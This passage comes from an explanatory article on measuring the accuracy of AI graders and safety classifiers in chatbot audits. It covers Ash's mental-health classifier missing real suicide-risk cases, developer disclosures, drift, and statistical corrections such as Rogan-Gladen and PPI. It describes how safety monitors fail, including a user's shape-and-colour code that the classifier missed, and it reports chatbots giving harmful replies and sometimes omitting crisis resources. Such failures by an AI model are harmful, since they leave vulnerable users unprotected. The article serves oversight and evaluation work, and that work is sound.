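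*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what such a cascade can miss. It examines 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Four of the six authors work for the company, and a fifth has received research funding from it.

Ash has a safety classifier that runs alongside the chatbot. An embedding-based model screens each user message for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and a slower language model checks the messages it flags. If the second model confirms the risk, the app displays a banner with crisis resources. The design resembles Microsoft's cascade, but it screens users' messages rather than the chatbot's replies. Because the classifier is a safeguard, a single missed message matters more than it would in an audit.

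The researchers had a large prompted model read each conversation four times, then sent psychologists the conversations that it flagged but the safety classifier had missed.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Positive readings needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the large model | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, also detected by the safety classifier | 300 | 156 |
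| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as real cases | 45 | 35 |

The classifier therefore missed at least 80 real cases. In 77 of them, the chatbot itself had given the user crisis resources. The other three all involved self-harm. Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%, but the 800 include hundreds of false flags. Among the 80 cases the classifier missed, the chatbot also failed in 3, or 3.75%.

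The team raised the number of positive readings required because the September rule had produced more false flags than the psychologists could keep up with, so the drop from 45 to 35 missed cases isn't evidence that the classifier improved. Under the stricter rule, the large model would have flagged 258 conversations in September, close to December's 224.

Psychologists also reviewed a random sample of 600 conversations, not just flagged ones, without knowing any of the automated verdicts. They found six real cases. The large model had flagged all six, along with five false positives. With only six cases, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 54% to 100%.

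The random sample also makes it possible to estimate the safety classifier's sensitivity, the share of real cases it caught, which the paper does not report and which could not be estimated by reviewing only the conversations it flagged. If 1% of conversations are real cases, the 20,000 contain about 200. The classifier missed at least 80 of those, so it caught at most 60%. The 1% estimate rests on six cases, so the true prevalence could be as high as about 2.2%, which would mean about 430 cases and a sensitivity of at most 81%.

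The chatbot gave crisis resources in all six cases from the random sample. From this, Stamatis and colleagues conclude that at most 0.5% of all conversations are cases in which the user gets no such resources. But only about 1% of conversations are cases, so this bound still allows a high failure rate among users at risk. Six successes out of six are compatible with a rate of more than 40%. The chatbot also gave resources in 77 of the 80 missed cases, which is more reassuring, although these were cases that the large model had been able to recognise.

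The study also ran four simulated tests. Ash and the six general-purpose models it was compared with all scored close to 100% on two of them, so those tests could no longer distinguish the models. On a third, Ash gave harmful replies to 6.2% of the original prompts, compared with 17% to 52% for the others. But these tests used Ash's language model without the safety classifier, so they can't show whether the classifier does better on simulated users than on real ones.

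Test sets also leave out some of what happens in live conversations. One Ash user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for suicidal thoughts and self-harm and colours for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in shapes and colours, the classifier did not react, though the chatbot understood and offered crisis resources. A classifier that reads each message separately could not interpret such a code, and a researcher writing test prompts would be unlikely to think of it.

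### What developers disclose

Developers who run classifiers on their own traffic publish much less about accuracy. Of the large studies, Sharma and colleagues disclose the most. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small prompted model, to discard irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 to grade the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Neither was a distilled grader, but Haiku had the same role as Microsoft's linear screen. Haiku's screen kept almost 90% of the conversations rated moderate or severe, so the study's totals are probably too low by about a tenth.

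The other validation figure, that more than 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of the human rating, is less informative. A grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe", which is the rarest. The study puts severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality at 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. At that rate, a grader that wrongly rated one in 1,000 of the other conversations as severe would flag more false cases than real ones.

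OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports even lower rates. It estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and compares detecting such messages to testing for a rare disease. It gives no error rates for its detectors. If 0.01% is the share of messages flagged, the detectors must wrongly flag fewer than one in 10,000 messages without signs of psychosis or mania. If OpenAI instead reached 0.01% by correcting a higher raw figure, the estimate depends on error rates that outsiders can't check.

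OpenAI also estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable replies in live traffic by 65% to 80%. If the new version's failures are subtler, the grader could miss more of them and exaggerate the improvement. For example, if its sensitivity dropped from 0.90 to 0.60, a true reduction of 50% would look like 67%, ignoring false flags. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found reductions of 39% to 52%. Those figures can't confirm or refute the larger ones because the conversations and the older model were different. The clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of replies.

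Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, has a small classifier that detects conversations about suicide and self-harm and triggers a banner, as Ash's does. In its account of the system, Anthropic gives detailed scores for Claude's responses to such conversations but no precision or sensitivity for the classifier. Anthropic's published protocol for self-harm says only that its detection systems are "regularly evaluated and updated". The overview of Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that prompted or specially fine-tuned Claude models detect violations in real time, but the figures are in separate data files.

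Small trained classifiers are likely to remain in use as graders. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is an open model that applies whatever written policy it is given, but OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it, and that the model can be slow and expensive to run.

Privacy makes independent checks difficult. In a pilot called Anthropic Insights, Anthropic gives outside researchers counts and descriptions of groups of conversations, but never the conversations. The researchers can choose what to measure, but they can't label a sample to find out how often the automated labels are wrong. Akpinar and colleagues likewise suggest validating graders on synthetic and public data to avoid routine human review of users' conversations, but this leaves the grader's accuracy on actual traffic unmeasured.

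Public collections don't have this problem. Epocrates, a medical information service, describes a study that used a large language model to find conversations about mental health in a newer version of WildChat. The researchers compared the model's labels with human labels on 370 conversations and found a sensitivity of 87%, a specificity of 95% and a precision of 67%. These figures imply that only about 38 of the conversations (10%) were real cases, so the sensitivity has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. Still, the company reports include no measured sensitivity.

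### When the traffic changes

A validation result describes the traffic at the time of the test. That traffic may change later if the company releases a new model or users start to use the old one differently. Suppose a grader flags 2% of ordinary replies and 25% of role-play replies. If role-play grows from 5% to 15% of traffic, the overall rate rises from 3.15% to 5.45%. An auditor would report an increase of more than 70%, although the chatbot responds to each kind of request exactly as before. Reporting the rates for the two kinds of reply separately would show that only their shares of traffic had changed.

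*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested how different changes affect a classifier that nobody updates. It used streams of 9,000 requests to a voice assistant and measured accuracy on the requests that the classifier was confident enough to answer.

| Change during the stream | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Requests switch from Portuguese to English | +0.1 points |
| Five new topics appear | −6.0 points |
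| Two pairs of categories swap labels | −9.5 points |

Swapping the labels did the most harm, even though the requests themselves stayed the same. The change of language was the most visible and did no harm. An alarm that reacts only to unfamiliar text could therefore go off when the language changes but miss the swapped labels. For a distilled grader, new topics correspond to new kinds of reply, such as role-play when the training data had none. Swapped labels are an extreme version of what happens when a developer revises the criterion or the teacher.

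*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a way to monitor and repair safety classifiers. An alarm triggers a request for 300 fresh labels, up to four times if the first repair fails. This fixed 79 of 100 test episodes. With as many labels as the data allowed, the number rose to 87, and the other 13 never met the standard. Repairs can also create new errors. In one experiment, further training on 480 labelled items raised the classifier's sensitivity by 6.3 points, but in four of five runs it blocked more harmless content than the original standard allowed. In an audit, these extra false positives could look like a sudden rise in bad behaviour.

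The procedure also collects labels only when the alarm goes off, so, as *Regime-Conditional Verification* acknowledges, nobody can confirm that a period without alarms was harmless. A grader that has begun to miss cases will flag fewer replies, and an auditor who reviews only the flagged replies may conclude that the chatbot has improved.

Replacing the teacher can change the reported rate even when the traffic stays the same. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave rates 30 points apart on EUDAIMONIA's requirement about hooks, so a developer who switched between them and retrained the grader could see the reported rate change sharply. Retraining on newer replies, which improved accuracy in the experiments with mathematics answers, also makes the old and new rates hard to compare.

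An auditor can avoid such a break by running the new grader over stored replies from earlier months, so that the whole trend comes from one grader. This works only if the replies still exist, and a company that deletes conversations for privacy may have only the old grader's verdicts. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* warns that its figures may vary over time because of changes in products, policies or measurement methods.

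## Validating a grader with a sample of human labels

An auditor can measure how well a grader performs in a particular audit by having people label a sample of the outputs it graded. The labels also supply the error rates needed to correct the grader's result. A published agreement figure can't replace these labels, even if it is very high. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a grader agrees with people on a share *r* of a model's outputs, the rate it reports can be wrong by as much as 1 − *r* in either direction. With 95% agreement, two models' rates could be off by 5 points in opposite directions, so only a true gap of more than 10 points guarantees that the grader ranks them correctly.

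In the earlier example, two models each show a behaviour in 10% of 10,000 replies, but the grader reports rates of 13.5% and 8.8%. Its sensitivity and specificity are 0.90 and 0.95 on the first model, and 0.70 and 0.98 on the second. The auditor does not know the true rates or the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and has a budget for 300 human labels per model.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

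The auditor first writes down the criterion, including rulings on borderline cases, and fixes the grader's version, prompt and threshold. If the auditor later adjusts the threshold to fit the human labels, the grader's agreement with those labels will overstate its reliability, and the auditor will need a fresh set to test it.

The auditor draws a separate random sample of each model's replies from the audit, because a single pooled sample could hide a difference in the grader's errors between models. If the models answered the same prompts, labelling their replies to the same prompts makes the comparison more precise. Taking one reply per conversation keeps the labels roughly independent, since a grader that misgrades one reply will often misgrade the next in the same conversation.

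At least three people then label each output without seeing the grader's verdict or the model's name. A person who knows that the grader flagged a reply may look harder for a reason to agree, which raises the measured agreement without improving the grader. Labellers do need to see the user's request. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers saw each harmful request as it was worded before an attack changed it, and the hired annotators first had to pass a quiz of ten labelled examples. Souly and colleagues paid $1.84 per reply for five annotators, and at that rate 600 outputs would cost about $1,100.

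The auditor uses the labels to build a separate table of hits, misses and false flags for each model. For the first model, 300 random labels contain about 30 cases and 270 non-cases. That is enough to measure specificity to within about 3 percentage points, but sensitivity only to within about 11.

### When the behaviour is rare

If only 1% of outputs meet the criterion, 300 random labels contain about three true cases and have a 5% chance of containing none. Even if the grader caught all three, its sensitivity could be from 29% to 100%.

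An auditor can find more cases with the same number of labels by sampling high-scoring outputs at a higher rate. The auditor then weights each label by the number of outputs it represents. Suppose 10,000 outputs contain 100 cases, and the grader flags 585 outputs, including 90 of the cases. The auditor divides the outputs into three score bands and labels 100 from each.

| Band | Outputs | True cases (unknown to the auditor) | Outputs represented by each label | Cases expected among 100 labels |
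|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 585 | 90 | 5.85 | 15.4 |
| Just below the threshold | 500 | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| All lower scores | 8,915 | 2 | 89.15 | 0.02 |

If people find 15 cases in the first band, two in the second and none in the third, the estimated total is 15 × 5.85 + 2 × 5 = 98 cases, or 0.98% of outputs. Without the weights, 17 cases among 300 labels would give a rate of 5.7%. Using the weighted counts, the grader's sensitivity is 88 / 98, or about 90%.

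The standard error of the estimated rate is about 0.26 points, compared with 0.57 for 300 labels from a purely random sample. Such a sample would need nearly 1,500 labels to be as precise.

That gain depends on the lowest band being almost free of cases, and 100 labels are not enough to confirm it. If the auditor finds none in 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or roughly 260 missed cases. With 1,000 labels and no cases found, that upper limit falls to about 27 cases. An auditor who suspects that the grader overlooks some kinds of reply should therefore take a larger share of the labels from the lowest band. If the auditor labels nothing there, the sample has the same gap as the one in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where people saw only outputs that another grader had flagged.

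### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Once the auditor has estimated sensitivity and specificity, simple algebra recovers the true rate. The flagged rate equals (1 − specificity) + *J* × prevalence, where *J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so

prevalence = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the first model, it gives (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 / 0.85 = 10%. The grader would flag 5% of replies even if none showed the behaviour, so only 8.5 points of the 13.5% flagged rate are evidence of it. Each point of true prevalence adds 0.85 points to the flagged rate, so those 8.5 points correspond to a prevalence of 10%.

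The flagged rate can fall below the expected rate of false flags by chance, and the formula then returns a negative number. Lee and colleagues, who recommend this correction for graded evaluations, cut off the confidence interval at zero.

The correction goes wrong if the auditor measures the grader's errors on one model and applies them to another. With the grader's error rates on the first model, the second model's 8.8% becomes (0.088 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 4.5%, but the true rate is 10%. This widens the false gap between the models from 4.7 points to 5.5. With the grader's error rates on the second model, the result is (0.088 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.68 = 10%.

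An auditor can reuse error rates measured on one sample for another if only the prevalence differs. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the true rate was 50% in the audited data and ranged from 25% to 75% in the labelled data, and the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. The simulation kept the grader's sensitivity and specificity the same in both datasets, which an auditor can't assume when the datasets come from different models.

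The corrected rate also has more uncertainty than the raw one. If *f* is the flagged rate among *n* graded outputs, *θ* is the corrected rate, and people labelled *m*₁ cases and *m*₀ non-cases, then its variance is approximately

[ *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*m*₁ ] / *J*².

For the first model, this gives a standard error of 1.6 points. About 77% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity, 16% from uncertainty about the sensitivity, and 6% from the limited number of graded outputs. Labelling more non-cases would therefore narrow the interval, but grading another 90,000 replies would barely change it.

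Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten cases and ten non-cases first, then using the error rates from that pilot to decide how many more of each to label. Here, their rule gives about 4.5 non-cases per case. A random sample has nine non-cases per case and happens to give the same standard error, but an even split would raise the standard error to 1.9.

Dividing by *J*² makes the correction unstable for poor graders. In Fiedler's biology test, where both graders had a very low *J* on Gemma's answers, the corrected intervals for Gemma's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 100%.

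*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the grader's rates of true and false positives in a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate, which finds the true rate that best fits the data within set limits. An extended version lets the grader's reliability vary between kinds of output. This would suit a grader that catches blatant cases but misses subtle ones, provided the auditor can tell the kinds apart.

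### Multiplying by precision

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also includes Gao's simpler correction, which multiplies the reported rate by the grader's precision. For the first model, precision is two-thirds, so the correction lowers the rate from 13.5% to 9%. For the second, precision is 79.5%, so the rate falls from 8.8% to 7%. Both corrected rates are too low, and they differ even though the models are equally bad.

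The method removes false flags but doesn't add back the cases the grader missed, so its estimate is always the true rate multiplied by the grader's sensitivity. This estimate is only slightly low for a grader that catches nearly everything, such as HarmBench's in Gao's test. For the smallest prompted grader in that test, the product is 2.7%, while the true rate was 45%. Gao acknowledges that the method does not correct for low sensitivity.

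The product is still useful as a minimum. To turn it into an estimate of the full rate, the auditor needs labels for some unflagged outputs too:

prevalence = flagged rate × precision + unflagged rate × share of cases among unflagged outputs.

For the first model, 13.5% of replies are flagged, and 66.7% of those are cases. Of the 86.5% that are unflagged, 1.16% are cases. The overall rate of cases is therefore 13.5% × 0.667 + 86.5% × 0.0116 = 9% + 1% = 10%. This is the score-band calculation with two bands, flagged and unflagged.

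### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a correction that doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The auditor takes the grader's average verdict on all outputs and adds the average difference between the human label and the grader's verdict on the labelled ones:

estimate = grader's mean on all outputs + mean of (human label − grader's verdict) on labelled outputs.

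If cases are labelled 1 and non-cases 0, the difference is +1 for a missed case, −1 for a false flag and 0 when the two labels agree. Suppose that among the first model's 300 labelled replies, the grader missed three cases and wrongly flagged 14 non-cases. The average difference is (3 − 14) / 300 = −3.7 percentage points, so the estimate is 13.5 − 3.7 = 9.8%.

The formula works because a human label equals the grader's verdict plus the difference between them, so the average human label over all outputs equals the average verdict plus the average difference. The auditor calculates the average verdict from the full set and estimates the average difference from the sample. The resulting estimate is right on average however bad the grader is, as long as the labelled outputs are a random sample of those in the audit and were not used to train or adjust the grader. Survey statisticians have long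 used this method, which they call the "difference estimator".

The standard error has two parts:

√(variance of the grader's verdicts / number of graded outputs + variance of the differences / number of labels).

The first model's differences are +1 for 1% of replies and −1 for 4.5%, so their average is −0.035 and their variance is 0.055 − 0.035² = 0.0538. The variance of the grader's verdicts is 0.135 × 0.865 = 0.117. The standard error is √(0.117 / 10,000 + 0.0538 / 300), or about 1.4 points. With the 300 human labels alone, it would be √(0.10 × 0.90 / 300), or about 1.7 points. Combining those labels with the grader's verdicts therefore gives about the same precision as 470 human labels alone.

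For rare behaviour, the same grader makes the estimate worse. At a prevalence of 1%, false flags outnumber cases by almost five to one, and most of the labels go towards measuring the grader's mistakes. The standard error is 1.3 points, more than twice the 0.57 from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the grader's contribution a weight that depends on how informative its verdicts are. The formula becomes

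estimate = mean human label + *λ* × (grader's mean on all outputs − grader's mean on labelled outputs).

The estimate uses only human labels when *λ* = 0 and is essentially the original method when *λ* = 1. For this grader, the best *λ* is about 0.64 at a prevalence of 10% and 0.15 at 1%.

The next table compares the methods for a grader with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95, using 10,000 graded outputs and 300 labels.

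| Method | Standard error at 10% prevalence | Standard error at 1% prevalence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.7 points | 0.57 points | Labels are a random sample |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.6 | 1.5 | Sensitivity and specificity are the same in the sample and the audit |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.4 | 1.3 | Labels are a random sample |
| PPI++ | 1.2 | 0.54 | Labels are a random sample |
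| 150 flagged and 150 unflagged outputs, reweighted | 0.9 | 0.31 | Labels are a random sample within each group |

At 1% prevalence, an auditor who labels a random sample of outputs gains almost nothing from the grader, even though it is right on 95% of outputs. Lee and colleagues found a similar limit for the Rogan-Gladen correction. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, the correction beats human labels alone only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%, however many outputs the grader scores. None of the seven large prompted graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between chatbot answers, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

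### How many labels a grader can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* sets a general limit on such savings. If the grader scores an unlimited number of outputs, the best unbiased correction multiplies the value of each random label by

1 / (1 − *ρ*²),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the human labels and the grader's verdicts. For the first model, *ρ*² is 0.56, so 300 labels could do the work of at most about 680. The main theorem is that when the grader is no more accurate than the evaluated model, this factor can't exceed two.

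In the paper's setting, a safety grader that is less accurate than the model it grades is no more accurate than a grader that never flags anything. The model's accuracy here is its score, the share of its outputs that are safe, and a grader that calls every output safe is right on exactly that share.

For rare behaviour, the factor of two follows from a limit on the grader's precision. Compared with a grader that never flags anything, a real grader gains one correct verdict for each case it catches and loses one for each false flag. If it is no more accurate overall than the grader that never flags, at least half of its flags are false, so its precision is at most 0.5. When cases are rare, *ρ*² is approximately sensitivity × precision, so it can't exceed about 0.5 even if the grader catches every case, and the factor can't exceed two.

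At 10% prevalence, the example grader is right on 94.5% of outputs and a grader that never flags anything is right on 90%, so the limit doesn't apply. At 1% prevalence, the figures are 95% and 99%, so it does. The actual factor there is only 1.15, which makes 300 labels equivalent to at most 345. The limit applies unless a grader makes more true flags than false ones, so it will often apply in audits of well-behaved models, which produce few outputs that should be flagged.

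In the paper's experiments on exam questions and chatbot answers, using a grader more than halved the number of labels needed only when the best current models graded much weaker ones. A slightly weaker form of the theorem also covers graders that output a continuous score.

The limit assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample, so an auditor can avoid it by sampling differently. In the last row of the table above, 300 labels split evenly between flagged and unflagged outputs give an estimate about as precise as 1,000 random labels do, at either prevalence. Using the grader to choose which outputs people label can therefore save more labelling than including its verdicts in the average.

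### Checking the grader on each model

In Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen, correcting both models with shared error rates made the false gaps worse. Fiedler also tried corrections with separate labels for each model. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in points, using the better of the two graders, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics (true lead +0.3) | Biology (true lead +4.8) |
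|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.4 (−4.4 to +3.7) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

On mathematics, both methods with separate labels gave intervals that included the true value, and PPI++ was about twice as precise. On biology, the Rogan-Gladen interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the right model first but overestimated its lead. It gave nearly the same answer with the other grader, so the labelled questions themselves may have favoured Gemma by chance. When a grader is this poor, PPI++ relies mainly on the human labels, so an unrepresentative sample will skew its estimate.

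Fiedler recommends estimating *J* separately for each model and checking whether the values differ before sharing error rates. The check needs labels for every model, so sharing then saves much less labeling. It can also miss a serious problem. In the invented audit, *J* is 0.85 for the first model and 0.68 for the second. With 300 randomly sampled labels for each, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.03 to 0.37. The interval includes zero, even though sharing the error rates would reduce the second model's estimate to less than half the true value.

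A more sensitive check compares the average gap between grader and human labels on each model. The grader's flag rate is 3.5 percentage points higher than the human rate on the first model's replies and 1.2 points lower on the second's. These gaps differ by 4.7 points, about two and a half times the standard error with 300 labels per model, so a sample of that size would usually reveal the difference.

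An audit report should let readers make such checks themselves. Fiedler says it should give each model's sensitivity, specificity and *J* with intervals, and state the number of labels, whether the models shared them, and which kinds of uncertainty the final interval includes. If *J* is low, he advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

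### The UK AI Security Institute's regression

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has developed a regression method for auditors who have several graders, models and human raters to compare at once. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, treat each score as a sum of effects:

score = baseline + grader effect + model effect + grader-by-model effect.

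For yes/no verdicts, the left side is the log-odds of a flag, which is the logarithm of the flagged rate divided by the unflagged rate. The grader effect measures how strict a grader is overall, and the grader-by-model effect measures whether it treats one model differently from the others. In the invented audit, the grader's log-odds are 0.34 higher than people's on the first model and 0.14 lower on the second. A regression without the grader-by-model effect would average these differences into a small general bias and attribute part of the false gap to the models.

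The method is Bayesian, so it uses the data to update a prior distribution for each effect and gives the auditor a range of plausible values. Itairs on the side of the group when a rater has few labels, drawing that rater's estimate towards the average of, for example, all human raters. Auditors can add other terms, such as reply length to test whether a grader favours long answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* notes that the same approach works for pass/fail verdicts, ratings and counts, and the code is public.

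All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data. In one, human and automated graders mostly ranked the answers alike but differed in how strict they were. Krippendorff's alpha between them was below zero, which suggests almost no agreement, but it rose substantially once the researchers removed each grader's general strictness from the predicted scores. An auditor can correct a difference in strictness with a constant.

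Dubois and colleagues treat the human scores as a form of ground truth, so any bias the raters share will look like a fault in the grader. The regression also compares average scores, so it can miss errors that cancel out. With the first model's error rates and a prevalence of one-third, for example, the grader flags exactly the right share of replies, so its estimated bias is zero even though 6.7% of its verdicts are wrong.

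A grader-by-model effect doesn't prove favouritism either. If the grader had the same sensitivity and specificity on two models with true rates of 10% and 50%, it would report rates of 13.5% and 47.5%. In the regression, the grader would appear harsher than people on the first model and more lenient on the second. An auditor should therefore compare the grader's sensitivity and specificity on the two models before concluding that it favours one.

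### Whether the grader can replace a person

Auditors sometimes need to decide whether a grader is good enough to replace human annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for this that needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the grader each match the remaining annotators.

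Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla label 100 replies, and we compare both Ana's labels and the grader's with Ben's and Carla's. Ana and the grader match Ben and Carla equally well on 80 replies, Ana matches them better on 12, and the grader matches them better on eight. If ties count for both, the grader is at least as good as Ana on 88% of replies, and Ana is at least as good as the grader on 92%.

The test then subtracts an allowance from the human figure, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. With an allowance of 0.15, the grader's 88% needs to be significantly above 77%. It is, so the grader wins against Ana despite doing slightly worse. The auditor repeats the test for Ben and Carla, adjusts for the number of tests, and accepts the grader if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

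On nine of the ten datasets in the original study, at least one of six large models passed with some form of prompt. Results also varied by criterion within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed when judging colour but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders. An auditor therefore needs to run the test separately for each behaviour.

The basic test is unsuitable for rare behaviour. If one reply in 100 shows the behaviour and the annotators all agree, a grader that never flags anything ties with them on the other 99 and passes easily. Calderon and colleagues describe a modified version for unbalanced labels. The test also assumes that the other annotators' collective view is the right standard. When they disagree widely, even a good grader is unlikely to pass.

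*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people label every item, which 11 of the paper's 20 datasets didn't meet. The test repeatedly resamples the items, draws a panel of at least three human labels for each, and replaces one with the grader's verdict. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the mixed and all-human panels. By default, the grader passes if disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, rises by significantly less than 10%. If the all-human panel has an alpha of 0.60, the mixed panel's alpha has to stay above 0.56. Because alpha corrects for chance agreement, a grader that never flags anything will fail if the sample contains enough items that people agree should be flagged.

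About 100 items are often enough for this test too, but the researchers advise against using it when human alpha is below 0.2. A grader can also pass while disagreeing with a minority of annotators, because the panels draw on the whole pool.

Passing either test doesn't make a reported rate accurate. A grader could be as reliable as a typical annotator and still report 13.5% when the majority label gives 10%, so the auditor would still need to correct the rate. Omar and colleagues found that 18 prompted models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. They did not test distilled graders, which would be trained on labels from models like these.

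## Checks that need few or no human labels

An auditor needs new human labels for every criterion and audited model. Cheaper checks can show beforehand whether a grader is worth that expense.

Most of these checks look for contradictions. If two graders disagree on 20% of replies, and each reply has one right verdict, then one or the other is wrong on each of those replies. Their error rates add up to at least 20%, so the worse grader is wrong on at least 10% of all replies. On EUDAIMONIA's requirement about hooks, for example, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave rates 30 points apart for the same replies, so one of them was wrong on at least 15%. But two graders that always agree may still both be wrong.

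### Agreement among several graders

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, which tested four graders on the outputs of attacked models, summarises a panel's votes in a Judge Concordance score. If *p* is the share of graders that flag an output, then

concordance = 1 − *H*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

*H* is the entropy of the votes, which is 0 when they are unanimous and 1 when they are evenly split.

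| Votes | Entropy | Concordance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 2 to 2 | 1 | 0 |

One dissenting vote out of four lowers the score from 1 to 0.19. The score ignores which label the votes favor, so it is 1 whether all four votes are for "harmful" or all four are for "harmless".

High agreement among the graders did not reliably mean high accuracy. For several of the 100 harmful requests in the study, the graders nearly all agreed with each other and consistently contradicted the human labels. Schwinn and colleagues also tested each grader on the outputs that the other three had all misjudged. Accuracy on these outputs fell to about 17% to 30%, from the usual 51% to 59%. It would not have fallen if the graders' errors had been unrelated.

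A general tendency to over-flag could explain much of this drop. Suppose four graders each flag 97% of harmful outputs and 90% of harmless ones, and their errors are otherwise independent. Each is right on 53.5% of a balanced set. Nearly all the outputs that three of them misjudge are harmless, and the fourth is right on only 10% of those. Four matching flags are little more evidence of harm than one, whether the graders over-flag in general or misjudge the same particular outputs.

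### Why graders share errors

Graders trained on the same labels learn the same mistakes, which is why the three designs that Huang and colleagues trained on identical data gave nearly identical verdicts. But graders from different companies also share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine large prompted models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had labelled. If *k* graders' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth about

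*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. However many such models an auditor adds, the total cannot exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine-model panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, which would be almost impossible if their errors were independent. Models from the same company shared only slightly more errors than models from different companies. Some of the "errors" may be defensible answers, because Kohli included many items on which people disagree. But even on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes.

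No comparable figure exists for a panel of distilled graders, but a shared teacher would probably raise the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.8, four graders would be worth about 1.2 independent votes.

Asking one grader several times helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by the same Qwen3 model. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

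The same problem limits a remedy in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which is to count an attack as successful only after collecting several flagged outputs for the same request. If 22% of flags are right, ten independent flags have a 92% chance of including at least one harmful output. But if the grader misjudges every reply to a request in the same way, ten flags are hardly better than one.

Split votes still help decide which outputs people should label. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of unanimous items and 63.1% of the others.

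### Dropping the requests that are hard to grade

Schwinn and colleagues also built two datasets. For ReliableBench, they ranked the 100 requests by the graders' average accuracy and kept the top 41. Average accuracy rose to 70%, from the 53% or 57% reported for the full set. The ranking required human labels, so an auditor can reuse the list but can't build one for a new criterion from grader agreement alone.

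Some of the improvement is probably luck. The balanced set has about 27 outputs per request, so some requests would look easier by chance. Even if all 100 requests were equally hard, keeping the best 41 would raise the average by roughly 5 to 9 points, depending on how much the graders' errors overlap.

Dropping hard requests also changes what the benchmark measures. Suppose two models each comply with 10% of the 41 easy requests, but the first complies with 10% of the 59 hard ones and the second with 30%. Both would have a 10% compliance rate on ReliableBench, while their true rates over all 100 requests are 10% and 22%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives subtle propaganda as an example of material that may be harder to grade than explicit violence, so a benchmark without the hard requests could leave out the less obvious harms. An auditor could use the grader for the easy requests and people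 for the rest. If people can't label the rest, the audit report should limit its conclusions to the easy requests.

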